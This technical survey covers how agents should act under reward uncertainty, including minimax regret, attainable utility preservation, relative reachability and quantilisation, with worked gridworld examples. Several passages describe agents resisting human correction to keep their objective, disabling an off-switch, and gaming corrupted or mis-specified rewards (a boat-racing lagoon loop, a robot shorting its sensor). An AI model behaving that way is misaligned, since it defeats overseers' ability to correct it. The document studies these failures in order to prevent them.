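Often nobody knows when the answer will come. If all the designers know is the average delay, Turner and colleagues recommend assuming that the person answers with the same probability p at every step. Among distributions over whole numbers of steps with a given mean, this one adds the least further information. It also makes the problem much easier. Planning with hidden information is PSPACE-hard in general, but here the assistant only has to solve an ordinary MDP with reward

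(1 − p) r̄(s) + p V*(s)

and discount factor (1 − p)γ. In the corridor with equal probabilities and γ = 0.99, V* is 544.5 in the corridor and 500 in room B. With p = 0.2, the new reward is 108.9 in the corridor and 104 in B, so the agent waits. With p = 0.05, it is 27.2 in the corridor and 29.75 in B, so the agent enters B. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.101, which means an average delay of about 9.9 steps.

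Turner and colleagues also write this reward as r̄ minus a penalty for reducing V* below what a reference policy would have preserved. The penalty has weight p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p = 0.1 and 1 when p = 0.5. The agent should therefore sacrifice more to keep its options open when the person is likely to answer sooner.

The formula assumes that the assistant's actions cannot affect when the person answers. Without that assumption, maximising POWER could be dangerous. As Turner and colleagues point out, the agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective.

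#### A test in two small grids

Turner and colleagues used two gridworlds to test whether this score matches ordinary judgments about side effects. In both, an agent has to reach a goal. The direct route in the first permanently pushes a crate into a corner, and in the second the agent may bump into a person walking back and forth. They compared an agent that only pursued the goal with one that also paid a penalty for changing how well it could pursue randomly generated objectives. After ten steps of each twenty-step episode, they scored both agents on how well they could still do under reward functions neither had seen.

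When the hidden reward was 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, the penalised agent scored 472 points higher in the first grid and 495 higher in the second. With the sign of this reward reversed, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower, so it could still pursue an objective and its opposite almost equally well.

In the crate grid, the penalised agent did better on 780 of 1,000 randomly generated reward functions, by 15.6 points on average. In the other grid it did better on only 493, and the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues do not know why. Caution does raise the score when the hidden objective penalises the side effect, but in the second grid it had little effect on the average over random objectives.

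### Measuring how much a move changes

Appendix F.9 of Turner's thesis defines a distance between situations in terms of what the agent could still achieve from each. Let D be a continuous distribution over reward functions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, let γ be below 1, and let Δ and Δ′ be two probability distributions over states. The attainable utility distance between them is

d(Δ, Δ′) = E over r in D of | E over s in Δ of V*(s, r) − E over s′ in Δ′ of V*(s′, r) |.

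For two single states, this is the average absolute difference between their best attainable values. Using distributions over states allows for actions with random outcomes.

In the corridor example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Multiplying values by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 turns them into long-run averages. From the corridor, the agent can settle in A, B or the corridor, and the best of three such draws averages 3/4. From A, it can only get A's reward, which averages 1/2. The distance from the corridor to A is therefore 1/4. The distance between A and B is 1/3, the average gap between two draws, even though the best attainable value averages 1/2 from both rooms.

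Turner proves that the distance is never smaller than the gap between the average best values. When the values are averaged first, gains under some reward functions cancel losses under others, as they do for A and B. The distance counts both, so a penalty based on it discourages an agent from both gaining new abilities and losing old ones.

The distance has several properties that make it a reasonable measure of irreversible change:

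- It is a metric for γ below 1. In particular, the triangle inequality holds for each reward function separately, so it also holds for the average.
- If the agent can move between two states in one step each way, their distance is below 1, while the general limit is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a move that the agent can undo at once therefore counts for less than 1 on a scale that runs to 100. The proof uses the same detour argument as before, with a detour of one step.
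- For a given policy, compare the visitation frequencies it produces from the two starting states. The distance is at most the largest total variation between them, meaning the amount of visiting time that would have to move to make them equal. This follows because some policy is optimal from both states, so its two values can differ only where its visits do.
- As γ tends to 1, a move that closes off more of the places where the agent could settle takes it further from its starting point.

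The building with three connected rooms behind door B illustrates the last property. The corridor now offers five places to settle, and the best of five draws averages 5/6, compared with 3/4 behind door B and still 1/2 in A. Entering B has a distance of 1/12, and entering A has a distance of 1/3. Worst-case proportional regret is the same for both doors, but this distance is larger for A because entering A destroys more options. With ordinary doors, all the long-run distances would be zero.

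The average over D is also easy to estimate. An agent can draw n reward functions, solve the MDP for each and average the gaps. With long-run rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 200 draws and ε = 0.1, this bound is below 4%, regardless of the number of states. Attainable utility preservation, the side-effect method behind the penalty in the gridworld test, uses estimates of this kind.

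### Dependence on the distribution

All these averages require someone to supply a distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, designers find both the reward and this distribution hard to specify. In the corridor, a designer who puts the probability of r1 at 0.90 sends the agent into B permanently, while one who puts it at 0.92 sends it into A. A designer with reliable probabilities might never have considered a worst-case criterion.

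A small error in the probabilities is less serious than this suggests, because the choice flips only where the two doors are nearly tied. If the correct probability is 0.90, wrongly entering A lowers expected reward by 0.1 per step. In general, an error of δ in q lowers it by at most 11δ per step. Turner proves related bounds, including that, for rewards between 0 and 1, POWER changes by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The optimal action can be much less stable. If all the probability moves from a reward function that gives a tiny reward in one state to one that gives the same tiny reward in another, the best action reverses, though very little reward is at stake.

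These bounds do not help when people disagree widely. If the correct probability is 0.5 and the designers use 0.99, the agent enters A, loses an expected 4.5 per step, and cannot come back when the designers discover their error.

Whether to wait depends much less on the prior than which door to choose. If the answer will come after nine steps, waiting is best for every q from 0.49 to 0.99. People who disagree about which door to choose could still agree to keep both available. Turner and colleagues suggest that existing methods for avoiding side effects work in roughly this way, in that the behaviour they produce does not depend much on D, but they leave a proof to future work.

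Minimax regret selects a policy that is optimal for the least favourable prior, which makes r1 ten times as likely as r2 only because r1's prize is smaller. A designer who rejects priors as arbitrary might find this one more arbitrary than most. But a minimax regret agent does not have to believe that prior to keep its guarantee.

The average loss can be small even when the loss in a rare case is large. If a candidate with probability 0.001 lowered the reward in B by 1,000 per step, the average reward in B would fall by only 1 per step. Averages over data raise a similar problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward function is learned from examples, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which the resulting policy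 can still have high regret. For example, if almost all the data comes from room A, a learned reward can be badly wrong about B while its average error stays low, and the agent may enter B because of that error.

A designer can at least check which differences between candidate reward functions matter. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions. They convert all reward functions that rank every policy in the same order to the same standard form, then measure the distance between standard forms. These distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret of optimising one reward function when another is true. They assume that every state is reachable and note that unreachable states can be deleted, so the reward in room U does not affect the distance. If several candidates are close together by this measure, how the prior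 divides its probability among them makes little difference.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit a demonstration

Demonstrations narrow down the candidate reward functions but usually leave infinitely many. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that much earlier work could ignore this because all the remaining reward functions served equally well in the applications considered. This is no longer true when the agent has to act in a new environment, where different reward functions may lead to different policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward function that fits the demonstrations, which may not be the right one. Others minimise the worst-case regret over all that fit, which is computationally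 hard and can be too cautious. A third group minimises average regret under a prior.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer the third approach but object to its usual prior, which draws every reward uniformly between −1 and 1. This prior makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In the building with three rooms behind door B, for example, B is the right door for a patient agent with probability 3/4 if the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform. Turner's option-counting relies on this asymmetry, whereas Lazzati and Metelli regard it as a bias to remove.

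Their own prior makes every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal. To construct it, they describe each reward function by two sets of numbers: the best attainable value from each state and the loss from each suboptimal action. They then spread probability evenly over all reward functions for which these numbers stay within certain limits, chosen so that each policy is optimal in a region of the same volume. Under this prior the two doors are equally likely to be right, however many rooms are behind B. Whether the number of options matters therefore depends on which of the two distributions is used, even though both seem to express ignorance.

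With the prior in place, linearity does most of the work. The policy with the lowest average regret is the one that is optimal for the average of all the reward functions that fit the demonstration, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. It has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and never randomises, then after rescaling:

- in a state the expert visits, the expert's action has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0;
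- in a state the expert never visits, every action has reward 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

They derive similar formulas for two models of an expert who randomises. In one model, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. If the model of the expert is correct, a policy that is optimal for the centroid in the demonstration environment is also optimal there for the expert's true reward.

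The agent can learn the centroid from recorded behaviour alone. If the expert never randomises, the agent needs about log(n/δ)/p recordings to learn the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of states the expert visits and p is the probability that a single recording includes the least visited of them. With n = 20, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 60 recordings are enough.

Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on 10 × 10 grids. In the new environment, the four movement actions worked in reverse, and in some runs certain cells were forbidden. The agent behaved much like a policy designed to match the expert's frequencies of states and actions, except that the agent gave equal weight to every state the expert had visited. These simulations show how the method behaves but do not measure the true reward it earns. The centroid rewards the expert's actions themselves, so the agent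 has an incentive to repeat them even where they now lead somewhere else. The prior may also no longer be neutral between policies in the new environment. So far, the method works only when one can list all the states.

Suppose the corridor example has three actions in every state, and that inside a room all three keep the agent there. An expert enters B and then always waits. The centroid assigns a reward of 1 to entering B and 1 to waiting there, so an agent in the same building does the same. In a new building where door B is locked, waiting in the corridor has a reward of 0, because the expert could have waited there and did not, while every action in A has a reward of 1/3. The agent therefore enters A and can never leave, although the demonstration contains no evidence that A is better than the corridor. If the new building also had a door to U, the agent would value U as much as A.

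## Comparing a policy with inaction or with a demonstrator

Under regret, the rival that a policy has to match changes from one candidate to the next. In the corridor, it enters A under r1 and B under r2. An easier standard keeps the same rival throughout. It takes a baseline policy π₀, such as waiting or copying a demonstrator, and requires

V(π, r) ≥ V(π₀, r) for every r in R.

If the agent can follow the baseline, the baseline itself always meets this standard, however many one-way doors there are. In Turner's counterexample, by contrast, no policy has low regret under every candidate reward function.

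### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this standard into a game. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The designer must therefore know the sign of each feature, for example that speed is good and collisions are bad. Let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals under policy π, and μ_E the expert's list. The agent looks for

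v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E],

where π may be a random mixture of policies.

v* is never negative. By the minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary chooses the weights first. The agent can then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy has a higher total than the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and the agent beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

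The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. At the end, the agent picks one of the policies at random. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the resulting policy's value is very likely to be at least the expert's value plus v* minus a small error. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng instead matches the expert's feature totals, so its policy is neither much worse nor much better than the expert's.

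Syed and Schapire compared their new algorithm with the matching algorithm in a driving simulation on a three-lane highway. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The matching algorithm hit cars at the same rate, while the new algorithm drove just as fast but hit 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The matching algorithm copied this behavior too, but the new algorithm drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

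Improvement over the expert depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. If designers are unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negation. Any departure from the expert's totals then does worse than the expert under one of the two, so v* is zero and the agent has to imitate the expert.

In the corridor, let the two features be the long-run shares of time spent in A and in B. If the expert waits forever, both features are zero for it, and an agent that flips a fair coin between the doors beats it by 1/2 for any weights. If the expert enters B, any chance of entering A reduces the agent's time in B, so the agent must enter B too. Adding a feature for room U brings back the problem with maximin. No policy can improve on the expert when all the weight is on U, so v* is zero, and if the expert waits, every policy ties.

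### Doing at least as well as inaction

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses inaction as the baseline for AI systems that can change a person's preferences. In its model, each mental state the person might be in has its own reward function, and a policy can do well under some of these functions and poorly under others, even if the designers know all of them. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every one of them.

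Doing nothing always passes the first condition, so Carroll and colleagues add a second, Pareto efficiency, which requires that no other passing policy does at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one. They compare this rule with seven other objectives and find that each can select a policy that is worse than inaction under some reward function.

Waiting in the corridor earns 0 under both r1 and r2, and no policy earns less, so every policy meets the first condition. The second condition rules out any policy that might wait forever, but it allows entering A, entering B or any random mixture of the two. The test therefore accepts both the maximin policy and the minimax regret policy, although they favour opposite doors.

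Another candidate reward function, r4, gives a reward of 1 per step for staying in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The minimax regret policy for r1, r2 and r4 enters B with probability 0.90, enters A with probability 0.05, and waits with probability 0.05.

| Policy | Gain over waiting, r1 | Gain over waiting, r2 | Gain over waiting, r4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
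| Enter A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Enter B | 0 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.05 | 9.05 | −0.95 | 0.95 |

Every policy that might enter a room now fails the test, so only waiting forever passes. The result would be the same if r4 gave a reward of 0.001 per step, because the test doesn't depend on the size of gains and losses. An agent that observes rewards could avoid this problem, because it could tell from the reward in the corridor whether r4 is true before choosing a door.

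#### Unreachable rewards

The candidate r3 has no effect on the test, because no policy does worse than waiting under it.

Carroll and colleagues use "unreachable" in another sense, for reward functions that represent preferences a person would not develop under any policy, such as what they would want if they were perfectly informed. Adding such a function makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy, because a policy must do at least as well as inaction under one more function. It makes Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy, because a rival can rule a policy out only if it also does at least as well under the new function.

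For example, if r1 is the only reward function, entering A is the only efficient choice. Adding r2 makes entering B efficient too, and adding r4 makes waiting the only efficient choice. Deciding which hypothetical preferences count can therefore determine the outcome.

#### Does the standard favour inaction?

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may be the only policy that passes their test in many settings. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now but welcome it once he believed them. Only inaction passes, which seems right. They then use the same numbers for an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired and wants them once she is energised. Again only inaction passes, although many people would think the nudge is a good idea. They argue that any rule that uses only the numbers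 must treat Bob and Diana alike, so the difficulty is not specific to their test.

They reply that if no action is better than inaction under every reward function, the designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is a reasonable answer when the situation is tolerable without the system, but a weaker one when waiting loses reward. In the corridor, waiting loses 10 per step if r2 is true, and the test does not count this loss.

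Designers could allow a small loss relative to inaction. With a tolerance of 0.1 per step under r4, the agent could enter a room with probability 0.1. But designers would have to choose the tolerance, and the same tolerance would mean something different under each candidate reward if the rewards had unrelated scales.

### Penalising the loss of reachable states

A penalty makes the comparison with a baseline more flexible, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider an agent with a known task reward that may leave out something important. They give the example of making an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent it, since the agent has to break eggs, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is high enough. At each step the agent receives

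task reward − β × d(s, s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty.

To define d, let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

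with the sum running over all states y.

If γ = 1 and the baseline state is the corridor, the penalty for entering A is 1/2, because the agent can no longer reach B or the corridor, which are two of the four states. The penalty for entering B is also 1/2. Room U adds nothing to the sum, because the agent can't reach it from the corridor either, but it counts in |S|. Adding ten more unreachable rooms would therefore reduce the penalty to 1/7, even though the agent could still do exactly the same things.

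With three connected rooms behind door B, the penalty is 2/3 for entering A and 1/3 for entering B. Like the distance in Turner's thesis, it favours the door that keeps more options open. Each term in the sum is the value lost under a reward function for reaching one particular state. The penalty averages these losses, whereas unambiguous desirability permits none.

#### Three baselines and their failures

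Krakovna and colleagues compared three baseline states: the agent's starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action (stepwise inaction). They also tried a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and chose the β that worked best. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour.

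- In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner. Under relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0, because it took the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it. With the other two baselines, it left the dish alone.
- In another room, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline and discounting, the agent scored 0. It collected the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoided this.
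- In the third test, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The simpler penalty scored 0 with every baseline, because the agent cannot return to the exact starting state in either case. Relative reachability scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable.

Without any penalty, the agents scored 0.8, 0.98 and 0 respectively. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline therefore did worse than no penalty in two of the three tests.

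### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best attainable discounted value under auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

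The denominator removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' overall scale. The designers do not need to include the true reward in the set, because the method assumes that an action that damages the ability to pursue many goals probably also damages the ability to pursue the true one.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. Suppose people will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Disabling the switch raises the agent's attainable values compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling it.

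Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and at most 20 steps per episode. Two had the crate and the walking person from the test described earlier. In the other three, the agent had to avoid disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
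|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of relative reachability to its use of an inaction baseline and a penalty that counts only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests with their choice of baseline and penalty. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

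The weight λ determines how strongly the method favours inaction. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for reaching it is exactly λ. The reward for the goal is 1, and the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

The corridor shows the opposite problem. Suppose the task reward is r1, γ is 0.99, and there are two auxiliary rewards, one giving 1 per step in A and the other 1 per step in B. The agent receives a penalty of about λ/2 for entering A, but only once, because no action changes anything once it is inside. The task reward is worth 99, so the agent enters unless λ is above about 196. A single finite penalty has no effect on a long-run average. If the agent instead receives the relative reachability penalty of β/2 at every step, with inaction from the start as the baseline, it stays out whenever β is above 2.

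#### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has to create or remove certain cells, and any disturbance of green patterns counts as a side effect, which its task reward ignores. These worlds have billions of states, so random rewards for individual states would be too hard to learn. The researchers instead trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations during random exploration into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

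Most agents trained for five million steps on sets of eight random levels and were tested on the same levels. The table compares the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
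| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. Larger values of λ again made the agent using the main method more cautious, until it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because using more auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grids.

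In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents. Its weight rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit.

### Preserving future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a similar incentive by assuming that the agent will later get another task in the same world. They draw this task at random from the possible goal states and reward the agent for how quickly it could reach the goal from its current state. An agent with only this reward has a reason to take the sushi from the diner, because a future task might involve sushi.

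To prevent this, they imagine a reference agent that starts the future task from wherever the baseline policy would have led. The agent gets credit for a task only when both have reached the goal, so its value for task i is

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))],

where Nᵢ is the number of steps to the goal from each starting point. The agent gains nothing from a task that would have been impossible by default. In deterministic worlds, Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline policy itself earns the most future-task reward, so an agent with no current task has no reason to depart from it. The incentives there are the same as under relative reachability.

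In the sushi grid, an exact version of the method interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. In a puzzle where two boxes blocked the way to two coins, agents rewarded only for being able to return to the start caused two side effects per episode. Collecting a coin already made a return impossible, so wedging boxes against walls did not reduce their reward further. The exact future-task agent caused no side effects. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for agents without it.

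### What counts as doing nothing

The two papers by Krakovna and colleagues recommend different baselines. The first recommends stepwise inaction, because it gives the agent no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The second recommends running the baseline policy from the start, because of a case in which the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty for the broken vase applies when the agent opens the door. After that, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Running the baseline from the start gives it a reason, but can also bring back the incentive to undo the other vase's rescue. Putting that vase back and closing the door both reverse an effect of the agent's own action, and whether that is desirable depends on whether the effect was part of the task.

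Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing. A stepwise penalty would not discourage the driver from spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would be worse. Following the road would be a better baseline, but this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

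Suppose the corridor floor is a conveyor belt that carries a waiting agent through a one-way door into A. Waiting now earns 1 under r1, and any policy that might enter B earns less. Entering A is therefore the only policy that passes the inaction test for r1 and r2, although its maximum regret is 10.

Krakovna and colleagues reply to a related worry by saying that the baseline should describe what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. This makes sense if the aim is to stop the agent from causing harm, but if the aim is to do well under the true reward, it matters little whether the agent entered the wrong room by acting or by waiting.

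Another approach is to ask who is affected. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that an agent need not avoid side effects that everyone likes. One of their proposals rewards the agent, when it finishes, by the average of

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

over possible value functions V for others who will act later, where s₀ is the starting state and s′ the final one. The agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off. If the only other person needs to get into room B, an agent that blocks door A loses nothing, while an agent that blocks door B does. The designers must then know something about what others want, which the random auxiliary rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

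## Shrinking the set of candidate rewards by assumptions and questions

Turner responded to the counterexample by giving up worst-case regret. One can instead keep that criterion and treat the candidate set as the problem. If the set contains every conceivable reward function, no policy can do well under all of them, even in a building with ordinary doors. Designers who want low worst-case regret then have to remove candidates by making assumptions or by asking someone who knows more about the true reward.

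### Pairing each reward with its reverse

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that observes rewards as it acts, but the observations may be wrong. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent sees. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

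Suppose that any true reward function is possible, together with any corruption. Their no-free-lunch theorem says that every policy then has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any true reward function r and its reverse, which replaces each r(s) with 1 − r(s). As noted earlier, a matching corruption makes the two look identical, so the agent behaves in the same way under both.
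2. At every step, the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy's total over t steps is G under r, it is t − G under the reverse.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under r. The highest total under the reverse is then t − m.
4. The policy's regret is M − G under r and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the reverse. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

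M − m is the regret of the worst policy under r. Choosing the r with the largest gap completes the proof.

This is the symmetry behind Turner's no-free-lunch theorem, except that this agent does observe rewards.

The proof does not depend on which states the agent can reach or return to. In the building with ordinary doors, suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. As before, an agent with a reliable signal has no long-run regret. If both readings may be reversed, it can do no better than split its time equally between the rooms, which gives a regret of 1/2 per step. The regret would be the same with one-way doors, so making every move reversible does not help when the candidate set is this broad.

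### Limits on corruption and an easy environment

Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt. They reject the natural assumption that observed and true rewards never differ by much, because all their examples violate it. The robot in the shower, for instance, observes the maximum reward when the true reward may be close to zero. The designers may also know that certain states are safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent.

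They then add three conditions that define an "easy" environment:

- The MDP is communicating.
- In every state, the agent has an action that keeps it there.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states outside the safe set have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Two natural agents can still fail when all these assumptions hold. One maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of problems in which at most two of the n states that might be corrupt are corrupt, and both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 for n = 100.

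After visiting every state, each agent settles in the one it rates highest. The set contains a problem with identical observations in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looks worst has the highest. For the Bayesian agent, this result holds under almost every prior, since a prior does not help if the data can never show which states are corrupt.

### Quantilisation

An adversary can exploit these agents because it can predict where they will settle. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the final choice random. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent walks at random until it has visited every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

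Suppose there are |S| states, any of which might be corrupt. The bound on regret follows in four steps:

1. Because high rewards are common, the list contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states.
2. At most q of these are corrupt, with a true reward of 0 in the worst case. The others have a true reward of at least δ.
3. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
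4. This is highest when 1 − δ = √(q/|S|), where it equals (1 − √(q/|S|))². No policy earns more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

A corrupt state can also have a low observed reward when its true reward is high, which can make the list shorter than step 1 allows. The final bound still holds, because a state that is not on the list cannot do harm.

With one corrupt state in 100, the best threshold is δ = 0.9. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of getting a true reward of 0.9 or more, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81 and its regret is at most 0.19. The upper bound on regret falls to about 0.06 with one corrupt state in 1,000 and rises to 0.75 if a quarter of the states may be corrupt.

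Randomising helps because corrupt states are often the ones with the highest observed rewards. It would not help if corruption were spread randomly across states. It also matters whether the agent randomises over states or actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state with an observed and true reward just below 1, and a hundred other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent picks randomly between the two states, so it chooses the good one half the time.

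Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Most of the other tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm for maximizing observed reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
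|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents did better in every case, though their results varied widely between runs. High rewards are too rare on this grid to meet the conditions for an easy environment, so the regret bound does not apply.

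### What one-way doors take away

A quantilising agent has to visit every state before it chooses one. Suppose 100 rooms have true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, in an unknown order, and one room's signal is corrupt. If ordinary doors connect the rooms, the agent can inspect them all, and its regret is at most 0.19.

If the agent starts in a corridor with a one-way door to each room, its random walk ends at the first door, so it sees only one reading, too late to act on it. The best it can do is pick a door at random, which gives an expected reward of 0.505 and a regret of 0.495. Always using the same door has a worst-case regret of 0.99. These figures would be the same if every signal were reliable, so the limit on corruption no longer helps.

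Everitt and colleagues also give a version for environments in which the agent cannot collect high rewards by staying put. It samples from policies that draw their observed reward from separate sets of states, so a single corrupt state can spoil only one of them. The bound is weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. It also assumes that each stationary policy behaves the same way in the long run, whichever state the agent starts in. This is false in the corridor, where an agent that starts in A stays in A.

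Better information helps more than randomising. In decoupled reinforcement learning, a term used by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can learn about the reward in one state while it is in another, for example from stories or from a person's evaluation. In a communicating MDP, the agent learns the true reward function in finite expected time and has no long-run regret if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. An observation from a safe state is always right, and so is the majority of more than 2q observations, because at most q can be wrong.

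The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other so that the agent can get to all the places it must observe from. If each one-way door had a window with a reliable view of the room's reward, the agent could learn everything it needed from the corridor.

### Asking about rewards

A person can provide the same kind of information by answering questions. Regan and Boutilier allow questions about any state and action, wherever the agent is, so the agent never has to try an action to learn its reward. Their "bound queries" have the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". The person can answer by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble, which is easier than naming an exact reward.

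The agent starts with upper and lower bounds on every reward and works as follows:

1. It computes the minimax regret policy for the current bounds.
2. If the maximum regret is low enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it picks a state-action pair and asks whether the reward is above the midpoint of its range.
4. The answer halves that range, and the agent returns to step 1.

Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing which state-action pair to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the pair whose reward has the widest range. "Current solution" multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's policy visits the pair, whichever is more, and picks the pair with the largest product.

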